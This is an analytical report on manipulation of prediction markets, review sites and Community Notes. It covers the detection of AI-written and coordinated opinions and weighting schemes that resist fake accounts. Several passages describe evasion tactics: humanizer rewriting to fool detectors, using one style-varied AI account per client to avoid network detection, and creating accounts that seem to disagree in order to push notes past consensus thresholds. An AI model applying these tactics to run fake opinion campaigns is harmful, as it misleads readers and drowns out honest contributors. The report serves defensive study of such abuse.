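In the clearest recent case of manipulation on Polymarket, traders did not need to persuade anyone. In February 2026 the site introduced contracts that paid $1 if Bitcoin's price rose over a five-minute period. Traders could buy a contract and then trade enough Bitcoin in the last few seconds to decide the result. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, found that after these contracts began, net order flow on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, jumped by about 50 per cent in the final ten seconds of each period. When the result was nearly even, about a quarter of the price move reversed within ten seconds, which suggests that the trades were not based on real news about Bitcoin.

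A side with a 90 to 100 per cent chance of winning just before the close normally lost 1 per cent of the time, but it lost 34 per cent of the time when an unusually large burst of Bitcoin trading went against it. Dai and colleagues identified 821 accounts as likely manipulators. Over two months, these accounts made $8.2 million in the periods with such bursts, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million.

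Dai and colleagues picked out these accounts by their profits, so some may have been lucky, but Polymarket's response provides a good test. In August it began settling the contracts on an average of Bitcoin's price, and it soon set the averaging period to the final 60 seconds, so a ten-second push counted for only a sixth as much. The 921 suspected accounts made $7.4 million in the 79 days before the change and $8,000 in the 79 days after it. Lucky winners would have done worse later anyway, but luck can't explain why the large bursts also stopped overturning results. Dai and colleagues attribute the manipulation to trades and don't describe any use of AI-written text.

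Most bets can't be settled by having a computer average a price. Whether a ceasefire has begun, for example, can depend on how people read the contract's wording. Polymarket has sent such disputes to a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA, whose votes are weighted by how many tokens they own. Suppose holders cast 20 million votes, 5 million of them from someone who has also bet on Yes. That person needs only about a third of the other votes to win both the dispute and the bet. Fake reports that the ceasefire had begun could help win those votes and so influence the payout itself, and no later event would prove the voters wrong.

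## Detecting machine-written and coordinated opinions

A site that wants to remove fake opinions can examine the text, the behaviour of the account that posted it, and the links between accounts. The text may show that a language model wrote an opinion. Behaviour and links are better evidence that accounts are working together, whether a person or a model wrote the opinions.

### Judging a review by reading it

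People are bad at recognising AI-written reviews. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025), Meng, Harvey and colleagues showed 288 British adults 50 reviews of home and kitchen products. Half came from Amazon customers and half from OpenAI's o1 model, which the researchers had told to vary the length and make about five mistakes in every ten reviews. Participants were right 50.8 per cent of the time, hardly better than chance, although their average confidence was 67 out of 100.

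Seven leading language models from early 2025 did no better than people, scoring between 35.6 and 50 per cent, but they made different mistakes. The models labelled nearly every review as real, so they caught only 9 per cent of the AI-written ones, while people caught 36 per cent. People distrusted glowing reviews, so they caught more of the fake praise but also rejected more of the honest praise. They missed more of the fake complaints, which could help a business that wants to damage its rivals. All the AI reviews came from one model and one set of instructions, so other fakes might be easier or harder to spot.

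The result for language models is already out of date. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) asked models whether AI had written a document's prose and, separately, whether it had supplied the ideas. In a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o (2024) got both answers right for 27 per cent, GPT-5.2 (2025) for 59 per cent and current leading models for 91 per cent. On the prose question alone, three current models were right for 94 to 95 per cent of all documents. The study also scored Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, on three types of case. Pangram was right for 98 per cent of documents of these types, and the three models for 98 to 99 per cent.

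### How detectors work

The GPTZero detector relies partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how surprising the words in a text are. A language model gives each word a probability based on the words before it. If the probabilities of the n words are p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, the perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. If the model gave every word a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. Language models tend to choose likely words, so their text usually scores lower than human writing. GPTZero also measures how much predictability varies across the text, since people tend to mix predictable sentences with unusual ones. Famous passages can mislead this method because models can predict them almost word for word. That may be why GPTZero labelled the US Constitution as AI-generated, a mistake mentioned in *pangram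 is good* (Wheeler, 2026).

The research organisation Epoch AI explains that Pangram is a neural network trained on examples of human and AI writing. Its developers repeatedly look for human texts that it wrongly flags as AI-written and train it further on those.

Short reviews are harder for any detector to classify because each word provides little evidence. Suppose human and AI words differ in average unpredictability by a quarter of the standard deviation for a single word. If the words were independent, a detector with its threshold halfway between the two averages would misjudge 25 per cent of 30-word texts, 11 per cent of 100-word texts and 0.3 per cent of 500-word texts. Real detectors use many more clues, but they also need enough words. Meng and colleagues analysed a sample of 1,000 Amazon reviews, which averaged 30 words, and only a tenth had more than 60.

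### Short and disguised texts

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested detectors on 1,992 human texts from before 2020 and on matching texts by four language models. It also tested them on the AI texts after StealthGPT, a "humanizer", had rewritten them to avoid detection. The table shows the results for Amazon reviews, averaged over the four models.

| Amazon reviews | GPTZero | Originality.ai | Pangram |
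|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviews wrongly flagged | 2.4% | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| The same, under 50 words | 3.0% | not tested | 1.9% |
| AI reviews missed | 3.3% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| The same, under 50 words | 8.2% | not tested | 0.7% |
| AI reviews missed after rewriting | 65.6% | 6.6% | 3.5% |

Short reviews caused some extra errors, but rewriting caused far more for GPTZero. These figures also somewhat overstate the detectors' accuracy, because Jabarian and Imas chose the best threshold for each detector and type of text after seeing the results. A site can't do that with reviews of unknown origin. When Jabarian and Imas applied one ordinary threshold to all the texts, Pangram flagged no human writing but missed between 1.3 and 2.7 per cent of the AI texts, depending on the model.

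If some investors disguise their AI text, the true share of AI posts on investor forums is higher than GPTZero's estimate, because GPTZero is weak at detecting rewritten text. Hirshleifer and colleagues cite Jabarian and Imas as showing that GPTZero can detect text rewritten by humanizers, but the August 2025 version of that study found that it does so poorly. Hirshleifer and colleagues' own test, in which GPTZero was 98 per cent accurate, used 1,000 investor posts from before ChatGPT and AI posts in the same style. Nobody had disguised the AI posts, and they were based on *Wall Street Journal* articles, so differences in subject may have made them easier to recognise.

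Tests on newer models show the same contrast between plain and disguised text. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human texts and 200 by GPT-5.3, Gemini 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5, including Reddit posts. Epoch AI tested detectors on passages of about 500 words, much longer than most reviews. The detectors caught nearly all the text that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote from simple requests. When the models were given five passages by an author to imitate, Pangram missed 10 per cent of their text, GPTZero 11 per cent and Originality.ai 18 per cent. Someone running many fake accounts could copy a different customer's style for each one.

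Cost is a smaller obstacle. Pangram charged about 0.4 cents to check an Amazon review, roughly 20 times the cost of generating one at the prices given earlier. At that rate, checking all 70 million reviews that Trustpilot received in 2025 would cost about $270,000.

### When most flags are wrong

Even an accurate detector can be wrong about most of the reviews it flags. Suppose it catches 95 per cent of AI-written reviews and wrongly flags 2 per cent of human ones. If a share π of all reviews is AI-written, the share of flags that are correct is

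0.95π / [0.95π + 0.02(1 − π)]

If 5 per cent of 10,000 reviews are AI-written, the detector flags 475 of the 500 AI reviews and 190 of the 9,500 human ones, so 71 per cent of its flags are right. If only 0.5 per cent are AI-written, the same detector flags about 48 of the 50 AI reviews and 199 of the 9,950 human ones. Only 19 per cent of its flags are then right, because there are far fewer AI reviews to find.

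Wheeler therefore advises buyers to ignore a detector's accuracy and ask for its two error rates. In the second example, the detector is 98 per cent accurate, but a program that labelled every review human-written would be 99.5 per cent accurate and would catch no machine-written reviews.

Small tests can't rule out the possibility that most of a detector's flags are wrong. A detector that makes no mistakes on 200 human texts, as in *Synthetic Sources?*, could still wrongly flag up to about 1.5 per cent of human texts. At that rate, if 0.5 per cent of reviews were AI-written, three quarters of its flags would be wrong even if it caught every AI review.

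In the same situation, cutting false positives to 0.1 per cent would make 83 per cent of the flags correct. A site can try to achieve this by raising the threshold, but that doesn't work with every detector. When Jabarian and Imas limited false positives to 0.5 per cent across all their texts, Pangram still missed fewer than 0.4 per cent of AI texts. GPTZero missed every AI text, because it had scored some human texts so high that no usable threshold could exclude them.

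A site can still use unreliable flags to estimate how much AI text it has if it knows the detector's error rates. In the example with 0.5 per cent AI reviews, the detector flags about 2.5 per cent of all reviews. Subtracting the 2 per cent expected from human reviews and dividing by 0.93, the difference between the two detection rates, gives the true 0.5 per cent. But if the real false-positive rate were 1.5 per cent, the true share would be about 1 per cent, twice the estimate.

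### Bursts of reviews

Fake reviews often arrive in bursts because the seller wants quick results. To find a burst, a site works out how often a product normally gets reviews and looks for periods with far more than chance would likely produce. If a product averages two reviews a week and customers act independently, it will get ten or more in only about one week in 21,500.

A burst of reviews in one week is a reason to look more closely at the reviewers, but it doesn't prove fraud. A site with 65,000 products like this one would see around 160 such weeks every year by chance, and sales, holidays and newspaper articles would cause many more.

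*Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns* (Overgoor, Tosyali and colleagues, 2026) searched Amazon's public review data for organised campaigns. Of the 100 most suspicious bursts of reviews, 87 were for products that the researchers had independently seen in Facebook recruitment groups. The method also found 92.2 per cent of the reviewers they knew to be recruits. The recruits were people who had bought the products, so neither an AI detector nor a purchase check would have caught them.

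Applied to Amazon reviews up to 2023, the method placed about one in eight verified five-star reviews in a group that looked like a recruitment campaign. Such a group can include reviews from honest customers, so this figure isn't the share of reviews that are fake. The 87 per cent success rate applies only to the 100 strongest cases.

### Products with the same reviewers

Products with recruited reviewers also tend to have more reviewers in common, because sellers recruit from the same limited pool of people. Amazon's Home & Kitchen category had about 6.1 million reviewers and an average of 170 reviews per product. If every customer were equally likely to review any product, two products with 170 reviews each would share an average of 170 × 170/6,100,000, or about 0.005 reviewers. If two sellers each recruited 100 people from the same Facebook group of 16,000, their products would share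 an average of 100 × 100/16,000, or about 0.6 reviewers, which is more than a hundred times as many.

He, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure*, used this pattern to identify sellers who buy fake reviews. They took the roughly 1,500 products from their earlier study of Facebook groups and added 2,714 competing products. They linked any two products with a reviewer in common, then measured each product's position in the network. The most useful measure was the clustering coefficient, the share of pairs of a product's neighbours that are also linked to each other. A product linked to ten others has 45 pairs of neighbours, so if 36 of those pairs also have reviewers in common, its coefficient is 0.8.

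He and his colleagues trained a program on 80 per cent of the products to use these measures to identify those whose sellers had bought fake reviews. They then tested it on the remaining 20 per cent, and did the same with other kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Buyers of fake reviews caught | Other products wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Links between products | 80% | 16% |
| Timing, ratings and similar data | 75% | 14% |
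| Words in the reviews | 56% | 7% |
| All of these, plus images | 83% | 12% |

Links identified many more buyers of fake reviews than the text did, but also produced more false alarms. More than a third of the products in the study had bought fake reviews. On a site where only 5 per cent had, just 27 per cent of the combined method's flags would be correct. The true figure might be somewhat higher, because some competitors counted as false alarms may have bought fake reviews without the researchers noticing.

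He and colleagues also sorted all 65,000 Home & Kitchen products into 20 groups without using data on which sellers had bought reviews. Two groups, with 3.4 per cent of the products, contained about 70 per cent of those that their trained program had flagged as suspicious. The sorting and the trained program used the same network measures, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if the measures were different.

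### Finding a dense block

Fraudsters can try to hide by also reviewing popular products that haven't paid them. Hooi, Song and colleagues (2016), in *FRAUDAR*, designed a method that this camouflage can't weaken. In its simplest form, it scores any group of accounts and products as

(reviews by those accounts of those products) / (number of accounts + number of products)

A group of accounts and products can be scored by dividing the number of reviews by the number of accounts plus products. If 50 accounts all review the same 20 products, the score is 1,000/70, or 14.3. If 50 ordinary customers write two reviews each, spread over 80 products, the score is 100/130, or 0.8. If the 50 suspicious accounts also review bestsellers, the score for the original 50 accounts and 20 products is still 14.3, because their 1,000 reviews remain.

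The program can't try every possible group, so it starts with the whole site and removes the account or product with the fewest reviews connecting it to the rest. It repeats this until nothing is left, then picks the highest-scoring group from all the steps. Hooi and colleagues proved that this group scores at least half as high as the best possible one. Their full version gives less weight to reviews of very popular products, so that a bestseller with many honest reviewers doesn't look suspicious.

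This limits how much fraud can stay hidden. In one set of TripAdvisor data, 50 fake accounts reviewing 100 or more businesses could be sure of escaping detection only if they wrote fewer than 2 per cent of the possible reviews, an average of less than one per business. The calculation assumes that at least half of each business's reviews are fake.

Hooi and colleagues also tried the method on 1.47 billion Twitter follows from 2009. It found a group of 4,031 accounts that followed, on average, 68 per cent of the same 4,313 accounts. The researchers checked samples by hand without knowing which accounts the program had picked. Of the sampled followers, 57 per cent looked fraudulent to them or had been deleted or suspended, compared with 25 per cent of accounts outside the group with similar follower numbers. Many of the accounts the method picked, however, showed no outward sign of fraud.

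### AI accounts that act alone

Both network methods work because operators reuse fake accounts. Suppose an operator has 100 clients who each want 50 reviews. If every account reviews 20 clients, the operator needs only 250 accounts, but the clients will share many reviewers. Using each account for only one client avoids this overlap but requires 5,000 accounts. At 12 cents per account, that raises the cost from $30 to $600, or 12 cents per review.

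Language models make the second approach practical, because they can write in a different style for each of the 5,000 accounts. Spreading a client's 50 reviews over a year can also avoid bursts. A business that normally gets two reviews a week would then get about three, which wouldn't look odd in any single week. But the client would have to wait much longer for the benefit.

This should be much harder on Amazon, where sellers want established accounts and every verified review needs a purchase. Suitable reviewers are therefore scarce, and that scarcity creates the links. Links are probably less useful on a site where accounts are easy to create and reviews need no proof of purchase. An account with only one review is a weak clue there, since about a third of Trustpilot's reviews in 2025 came from people posting for the first time.

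*TH-GNN* (2026), which proposes a detector for fake profiles run by AI agents, argues that timing and links still help identify them when the text looks genuine. That is probably true of agents that share targets or schedules, but less so of agents deliberately kept apart. The Amazon and Twitter results can't show whether it holds for AI agents, because they come from people and simple bots before 2024. A site can also look for links the public can't see, such as shared internet addresses, which Hooi and colleagues suggest adding to their method.

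Honest users who write with chatbots could start to look coordinated. If a thousand customers ask the same chatbot to write up their complaints about a delivery company after a strike, their reviews will arrive at about the same time and may sound alike. A site that treats similar wording and a sudden burst of reviews as proof of a campaign would delete these real complaints.

### Why perfect detection of AI text wouldn't be enough

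Suppose a site has 10,000 reviews, of which 1,000 are AI-written. Of those, 900 are from honest customers who wanted help with the writing and 100 are fake. Another 400 fakes are among the 9,000 human-written reviews. A perfect AI detector would let the site delete all 1,000 AI-written reviews, but this would remove 900 honest opinions and leave 400 fakes. The share of fakes would fall only from 5 to 4.4 per cent.

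People can easily lie without AI. Paid writers on Seeking Alpha did, and so did the recruited Amazon customers studied in *The Fault in the Stars* (Oak and Shafiq, 2021). Some later AI-written articles on Seeking Alpha seem to have contained useful information, but a detector would have given readers a reason to ignore it.

Detecting who supplied the ideas would be more useful than detecting who wrote the prose. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, three current models correctly judged who supplied the ideas for 89 to 90 per cent of documents. A guest who describes a broken shower and has a chatbot tidy up the grammar would then count as the source of the complaint, but so would a rival who invents the broken shower and asks a chatbot to describe it.

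Detectors of machine-written text can't help with opinions that consist only of a number. A forecaster can ask a chatbot for a probability and type "70%" into Metaculus, and a customer can leave a four-star rating without writing anything.

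## Weighting opinions by reliability and independence

When a detector makes a mistake, it either deletes an honest opinion or leaves a fake one at full strength. A site can instead keep every opinion and give more influence to contributors who are more reliable or independent, which is called reweighting. The site then doesn't have to decide who is fake, but it needs evidence to set the weights, and accounts that act together can often supply false evidence.

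### Trimmed means

A trimmed mean discards a fixed share of the highest and lowest opinions and averages the rest. The median is the extreme case, keeping only the middle. Suppose 100 honest forecasts are centred on 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and we trim a tenth of the total from each end. If someone adds 10 fakes of 100 per cent, trimming removes them all and gives 51.8 per cent, compared with 54.5 for the ordinary mean. If someone adds 20 fakes, eight remain after trimming and the trimmed mean rises to 56.2 per cent.

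Trimming works badly for star ratings, because a fake five-star score looks just like an honest one. It can also remove honest complaints. Suppose 100 guests rate a hotel honestly, and 60 give five stars, 20 give four and 20 give one, for an average of 4.0. Trimming a tenth of the ratings from each end raises the average to 4.25, and trimming a fifth raises it to 4.67, because it removes every one-star review.

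### Weights from a track record

Where answers eventually become known, a site can give more weight to people who have been accurate. If people's errors are independent, the best weight for each person is inversely proportional to their error variance. If a skilled forecaster has an error variance of 0.5 and a novice has an error variance of 2, the skilled forecaster should get four times the novice's weight, which gives the combined forecast an error variance of 0.40. Equal weights give 0.625, which is worse than using the skilled forecaster alone.

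Accuracy is hard to measure. If errors follow a bell curve, an estimate of someone's error variance is typically off by about 45 per cent after 10 questions and 14 per cent after 100, so weights based on short records reflect a lot of luck. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) similarly explains that a simple majority vote is surprisingly hard to beat partly because it has no weights for noisy data to distort.

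An operator can also build up trust in its accounts in order to misuse it. Suppose a site gives proven forecasters five times the weight of everyone else. If one operator runs a fifth of the accounts, and only those accounts have earned the extra weight, they hold 56 per cent of the total weight, enough to control a weighted median. Earning that much trust used to take skill, but an operator can now run one of the best AI forecasters on every account.

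### The influence limiter

*Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, by Resnick and Sami, summarises the influence limiter, a rule they published in 2007. Under this rule, an account can do no more harm than the good it has already done, plus a small allowance.

The limiter works on a system that predicts whether a particular user will like an item, such as a restaurant. When the user later rates the restaurant, the system checks whether each other account's rating moved the prediction closer to the user's opinion, then adds the improvement to that account's credit or subtracts the damage. The system limits how far an account can move a prediction, so that the most damage it could do never exceeds its credit. New accounts start with a credit of c/n, where n is the number of fake accounts the site wants to withstand and c is the total damage it will accept.

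The table follows an account that starts with a credit of 0.1, tries to raise a prediction from 50 to 90 per cent each time, and is always right. The system measures damage by squared error.

| Correct ratings so far | Credit | Highest prediction allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 59% |
| 1 | 0.18 | 66% |
| 2 | 0.32 | 75% |
| 3 | 0.51 | 87% |
| 4 | 0.74 | 90% |

After four correct ratings, the account could push a bad restaurant to 90 per cent. This would use up 0.56 of its credit, so its next push could reach only 66 per cent. Each account's harm can exceed its help by at most c/n, so n accounts together can do at most c of net damage.

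Resnick and Sami argue that attackers then have no incentive to attack, but an attacker who cares about some restaurants more than others may still have one. An operator could earn credit by accurately rating 50 restaurants that nobody paid it to rate, then use that credit to give a false rating to the one it was paid to rate. The limiter does force the operator to provide useful ratings first. But it counts only a rating's immediate effect, not its influence on later predictions, a gap that Resnick and Sami acknowledge.

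This protection also loses some information from honest people. While an account's credit is small, each correct rating in the example roughly doubles it. If the site makes the starting credit a thousand times smaller, an honest rater who is always right needs about ten more ratings to gain the same influence. Resnick and Sami prove more generally that the information lost from each honest rater grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of n/c, and that in the worst case no equally robust method can do much better.

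They also prove that no useful system can withstand an unlimited number of fake accounts, because some will look like experts by luck. If 1,000 accounts guess at random on ten yes-or-no items, about one will get all ten right.

### Weights that allow for shared errors

Weights based on accuracy alone ignore whether the accurate contributors all make the same mistakes. To allow for this, let w be the list of weights, which add up to 1, and let Σ be the table of error covariances, with each contributor's own error variance on the diagonal. The combined opinion then has an error variance of wᵀΣw. At the minimum, moving a little weight from one contributor to another makes no difference to this variance, so every contributor's error must have the same covariance with the combined error. These covariances are the entries of Σw. Setting them all equal and making the weights add up to 1 gives

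w = Σ⁻¹1 / (1ᵀΣ⁻¹1)

where **1** is a column of ones.

Suppose ten people make independent errors, each with a variance of 1, while ten bots make errors with a variance of only 0.5 but a correlation of 0.9. The error variance is 0.1 for the people's average and 0.5 × (0.9 + 0.1/10), or 0.455, for the bots' average. To minimize the error variance of the combined average, the bots' share of the weight should therefore be (1/0.455)/(1/0.1 + 1/0.455), or 18 per cent.

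| Weighting | Bots' share | Error variance |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 0% | 0.100 |
| Equal weights | 50% | 0.139 |
| Weights by accuracy alone | 67% | 0.213 |
| Best weights | 18% | 0.082 |

Each bot is more accurate than any of the people, but giving the bots more weight for their accuracy produces the worst result in the table. The best weights give the bots a little influence and produce a better result than using the people's opinions alone.

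These weights also limit how much influence an operator can gain by adding bots. A single bot would get 16.7 per cent of the weight, and a thousand would get 18.2 per cent between them. Adding random noise to each bot's answers doesn't help the operator, because noise lowers the correlation between the bots' errors but not the covariance. If the noise doubles each bot's error variance, the ten bots' share falls to 16.5 per cent.

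On yes-or-no questions, the luck that inflates correlations between forecasters' errors adds the same amount to every entry of Σ, so it doesn't change the best weights.

The formula has two serious weaknesses. It needs a lot of data, since 20 contributors have 210 variances and covariances to estimate, and 1,000 contributors have about half a million. It also relies on past answers. If accounts answer independently for a year and then all push the same way, the formula will still weight them as independent sources during the push, and the weights can be corrected only afterwards.

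The best weights can be negative, which is risky when Σ is uncertain. Suppose two forecasters have error variances of 1 and 4, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. The best weights are 133 and −33 per cent, because the errors they share are larger in the weaker forecast, and subtracting some of that forecast cancels part of the shared error. An attacker who works out that an account has a negative weight can exploit it by reporting the opposite of what they want people to believe.

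### A test with fifteen language models

In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) tested whether learned weights improve on simple averages. He asked 15 models, from small ones that run on a single computer to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to estimate probabilities for 254 questions from Manifold. The models couldn't search for news. He fitted the weights on the 160 older questions, then tested them on the 94 that resolved after every model's training data ended.

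| Method | Brier score on the 94 questions (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Median | 0.343 |
| Mean | 0.313 |
| Neural network | 0.264 |
| Always saying 50% | 0.250 |
| Logistic regression | 0.241 |

Logistic regression gives each model a fixed weight, while the neural network can combine the forecasts in more complicated ways. Both had lower scores than any single model. The neural network beat the mean on 62 of the 94 questions and logistic regression on only 46, so logistic regression's larger average gain came from a minority of questions.

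Douven concludes that the learned weights reward independence. Across the 15 models, nine of which had negative weights, the size of a model's weight had a correlation of 0.48 with how independent its errors were, and almost none with its accuracy. With so few models, chance alone would produce a correlation that strong about 7 per cent of the time.

Much of the improvement may instead come from caution. The plain mean was so overconfident that always forecasting 50 per cent would have achieved seven eighths of logistic regression's gain. Douven also found a simple formula, using only the difference between two models' forecasts, that scored 0.243, but it can't produce a probability below 27 or above 73 per cent. Caution doesn't explain all of the improvement, because logistic regression ranked true statements above false ones 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the mean.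 A fairer test would compare learned weights with a plain average pulled towards 50 per cent.

### Estimating reliability without the answers

Review sites rarely learn the right answer, so they must judge contributors by comparing them with one another. Alexander Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard method in 1979. It starts with a provisional answer to each question, such as the majority's, and assumes those answers are true to estimate how often each contributor is wrong. It then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to the contributors who seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

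According to *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013), the method can identify experts even when most contributors are spammers, whose answers would overwhelm the experts' in a majority vote. It does worse than a majority vote when experts are good at only one type of question, because it gives their answers more weight on the other types too.

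Dawid and Skene's method assumes that contributors make their mistakes independently, so a bloc that gives identical answers looks extremely reliable. Suppose five honest people are each right 80 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions. Their majority answer would be right 94 per cent of the time. If four accounts then join and all copy a chatbot that is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority answer would be right only 73 per cent of the time, because the bloc's answer wins whenever at least one honest person agrees with it.

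Reweighting makes this worse. The copiers match the majority's answer 87 per cent of the time and each honest person only 69 per cent, so the method gives the copiers more weight. In the next round the copiers' answer wins on every question, even when all five honest people disagree with it. The copiers now seem perfect, the honest people seem barely better than guessing, and the final answers are right 60 per cent of the time.

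Attackers can exploit methods that weight numerical answers by crowd workers' estimated reliability. *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (2021) found that attacks could greatly increase the error of two such methods. Taking a median of several weighted averages substantially reduced the damage.

### Peer prediction

Peer prediction scores people by comparing their answers with other people's, so that honesty is the best strategy if everyone else is honest. A common version awards a point when two people agree about the same product and deducts a point when their answers about two different products match. Someone who calls every product good is as likely to match on different products as on the same one, so the points cancel out on average.

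Suppose half of all products are good and honest reviewers judge them correctly 80 per cent of the time. Two honest reviewers' verdicts match 68 per cent of the time on the same product and 50 per cent on different products, so each reviewer expects 0.18 points per comparison, the difference between the two rates. A lone reviewer who copies a chatbot that is right 60 per cent of the time expects 0.06 points. But two reviewers who copy the same chatbot always agree about the same product, so each expects 0.50. Once copiers make up more than about 21 per cent of reviewers, they expect more points than honest reviewers do.

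*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a remedy in which the site asks a chatbot the same questions, then compares reviewers' answers only among products to which the chatbot gave the same verdict. If the copiers' answers are identical to those the site got, they match on every product, so the copiers score zero. Honest reviewers still score about 0.17, because their answers contain information that the chatbot's don't.

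To test this, they replaced some of the workers in a set of real human labels with simulated cheats. Up to a fifth of the workers copied GPT-4, and other cheats answered randomly or usually gave the most common label. The table shows how often each method scored a real worker above a cheat. Guessing would do so 50 per cent of the time.

| Method | Labels for toxic comments | Preferences between chatbot answers |
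|---|---|---|
| Dawid–Skene | 85% | 68% |
| Ordinary peer prediction | 89% | 70% |
| Peer prediction with the site's own chatbot answers | 91% | 85% |

In the worst tenth of trials on the preference task, Dawid–Skene scored 41 per cent or lower, which means it tended to rank cheats above real workers in those trials. The corresponding figure for the new method was 77 per cent. However, the simulated copiers used the same model as the site, and Zhang and colleagues found that answers from a different model removed less of the copiers' agreement.

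The site's chatbot does not help against a bloc that agrees on some other rule, such as calling every product good if its name begins with a letter from A to M. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction to train and evaluate language models. It proves that peer prediction penalises a participant who deceives alone, but leaves collusion as an open problem.

People can find such rules without talking to each other. *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment in which three players each secretly received one of two kinds of sweet and reported which one they had. They earned $1.50 a round if they all reported M&M's, but $0.91 on average if they all told the truth. After 20 rounds, players in about 46 per cent of games were reporting M&M's whatever they had received, while players in at most 5 per cent of games had settled on telling the truth.

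When Gao and colleagues instead paid a flat 90 cents a round, two thirds of the players were truthful throughout. These players were alone and couldn't see anyone else's reports, so payment wasn't the only difference. Peer prediction clearly led some players to lie, but telling the truth took no effort in this game, and the method may be more useful where an honest answer takes work.

### Answers that are more popular than expected

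*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) suggests asking people for their own answer and for a prediction of how many others will agree with it. The method then selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

For example, most people wrongly say that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know that it is Harrisburg expect to be outnumbered. Philadelphia therefore gets fewer votes than predicted, so the rule picks Harrisburg. Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the rule made 21.3 per cent fewer errors than a majority vote. It reduced errors by 48 per cent for state capitals but only 14 per cent for general knowledge.

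The surprisingly popular rule is easier to manipulate than a majority vote. Suppose 70 of 100 honest people correctly answer Yes, and their average prediction is that 60 per cent will. An attacker would need 41 fake accounts to win a majority vote for No, but only 11 under the surprisingly popular rule if those accounts answer No and predict that everyone else will answer Yes. The Yes vote then falls to 63.1 per cent while the average prediction rises to 64.0 per cent, so the rule selects No.

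Prelec and colleagues recognise this danger and recommend a scoring system called the Bayesian truth serum, which rewards accurate predictions and surprisingly popular answers. It gives people a reason to be honest if they care about their score, but someone paid by a hotel to lie may not. Using the median prediction instead of the mean would at least stop a few extreme predictions from deciding the result.

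The rule could also fail when people use chatbots honestly. If 70 people copy an answer from the same chatbot without knowing the others did too, they may expect only half the crowd to agree. The chatbot's answer then becomes surprisingly popular, whether or not it is right. If they knew how many others had asked the chatbot, they would predict more agreement and the answer would lose its advantage.

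### Agreement across viewpoints

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, lets volunteers write notes about misleading posts and rate one another's notes. It publishes a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, describe its core model, which predicts each rating, from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful), as

average rating + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

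The software estimates these quantities from the ratings alone. Viewpoint is a single number that typically reflects political orientation. A note's helpfulness must exceed 0.40.

Suppose 1,000 raters with a viewpoint of −0.5 all rate a note 1, and ten raters at +0.5 all rate it 0. A straight line through these ratings is at 0.5 in the middle of the viewpoint spectrum. Subtracting the average rating in the model, about 0.17, gives a helpfulness score of 0.33, so the note stays unpublished. Another 1,000 ratings of 1 from raters at −0.5 wouldn't raise the score. If both sides rate the note 1, it scores 0.83. The real software also pulls scores towards zero, but the principle is the same.

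A one-sided bloc therefore gains little, but an operator can create accounts that appear to disagree, because the software infers their viewpoints from past ratings. Selvam and colleagues simulated 100 such accounts, each of which rated 100 existing notes. They used a language model's numerical summary of each note's text to help choose ratings that would spread the accounts across most of the spectrum. Fewer than ten well-placed ratings could then have pushed 7.0 to 10.7 per cent of notes with below-median scores over the threshold. The researchers estimate the cost at $30.50 per note, almost all of it for phone plans.

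The simulation covers only the core model. X also looks for accounts that often rate the same notes, checks scores without the most active raters, and requires at least four helpful ratings from each side. After this research, X began calculating a second score using only ratings it had requested from contributors, and it now withholds a note if the two scores differ too much. If X requested ratings from one account in a hundred, an attacker would need a hundred times as many accounts, which would cost about $3,000.

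Accounts can also block good notes. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran the published software on simulated ratings by 10,750 people. When about 20 per cent of raters marked down every helpful note from one side, the software published none of that side's helpful notes, while the other side's were unaffected. If honest raters were polarised or favoured notes from one side, as few as 5 per cent of raters doing this could be enough. The software filters out unreliable raters, but a large enough bloc changes the consensus against which the filter measures them.

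*Needs More Ratings* (2026) points out that nobody has formally established what this kind of ranking guarantees, whereas the influence limiter has a proven bound. It also notes that in late 2025 X added a second model so it could publish notes after fewer ratings. That may get good notes to readers sooner, but Selvam and colleagues found that notes with fewer ratings tend to be easier to manipulate.

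A hotel site could use the same idea to find complaints that business travellers and families both consider fair. It would first have to work out which differences between guests matter. Selvam and colleagues warn that a model with more dimensions might select for agreement between people who differ only in their taste for humour or writing style.

### Newcomers and correct minorities

Any rule that relies on a track record gives newcomers little influence, and many reviewers on sites such as Trustpilot are newcomers. Ignoring them would discard much honest information, but giving each of them full weight would encourage manipulators to create many new accounts.

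One compromise is to give newcomers, as a group, a fixed share of the rating. Suppose established reviewers give a hotel 3.6 stars and newcomers get 20 per cent of the weight. Even if every newcomer is a fake who gives five stars, the rating rises only to 3.88. The drawback is that a large number of fakes would leave honest newcomers with little influence, because both groups share the same 20 per cent.

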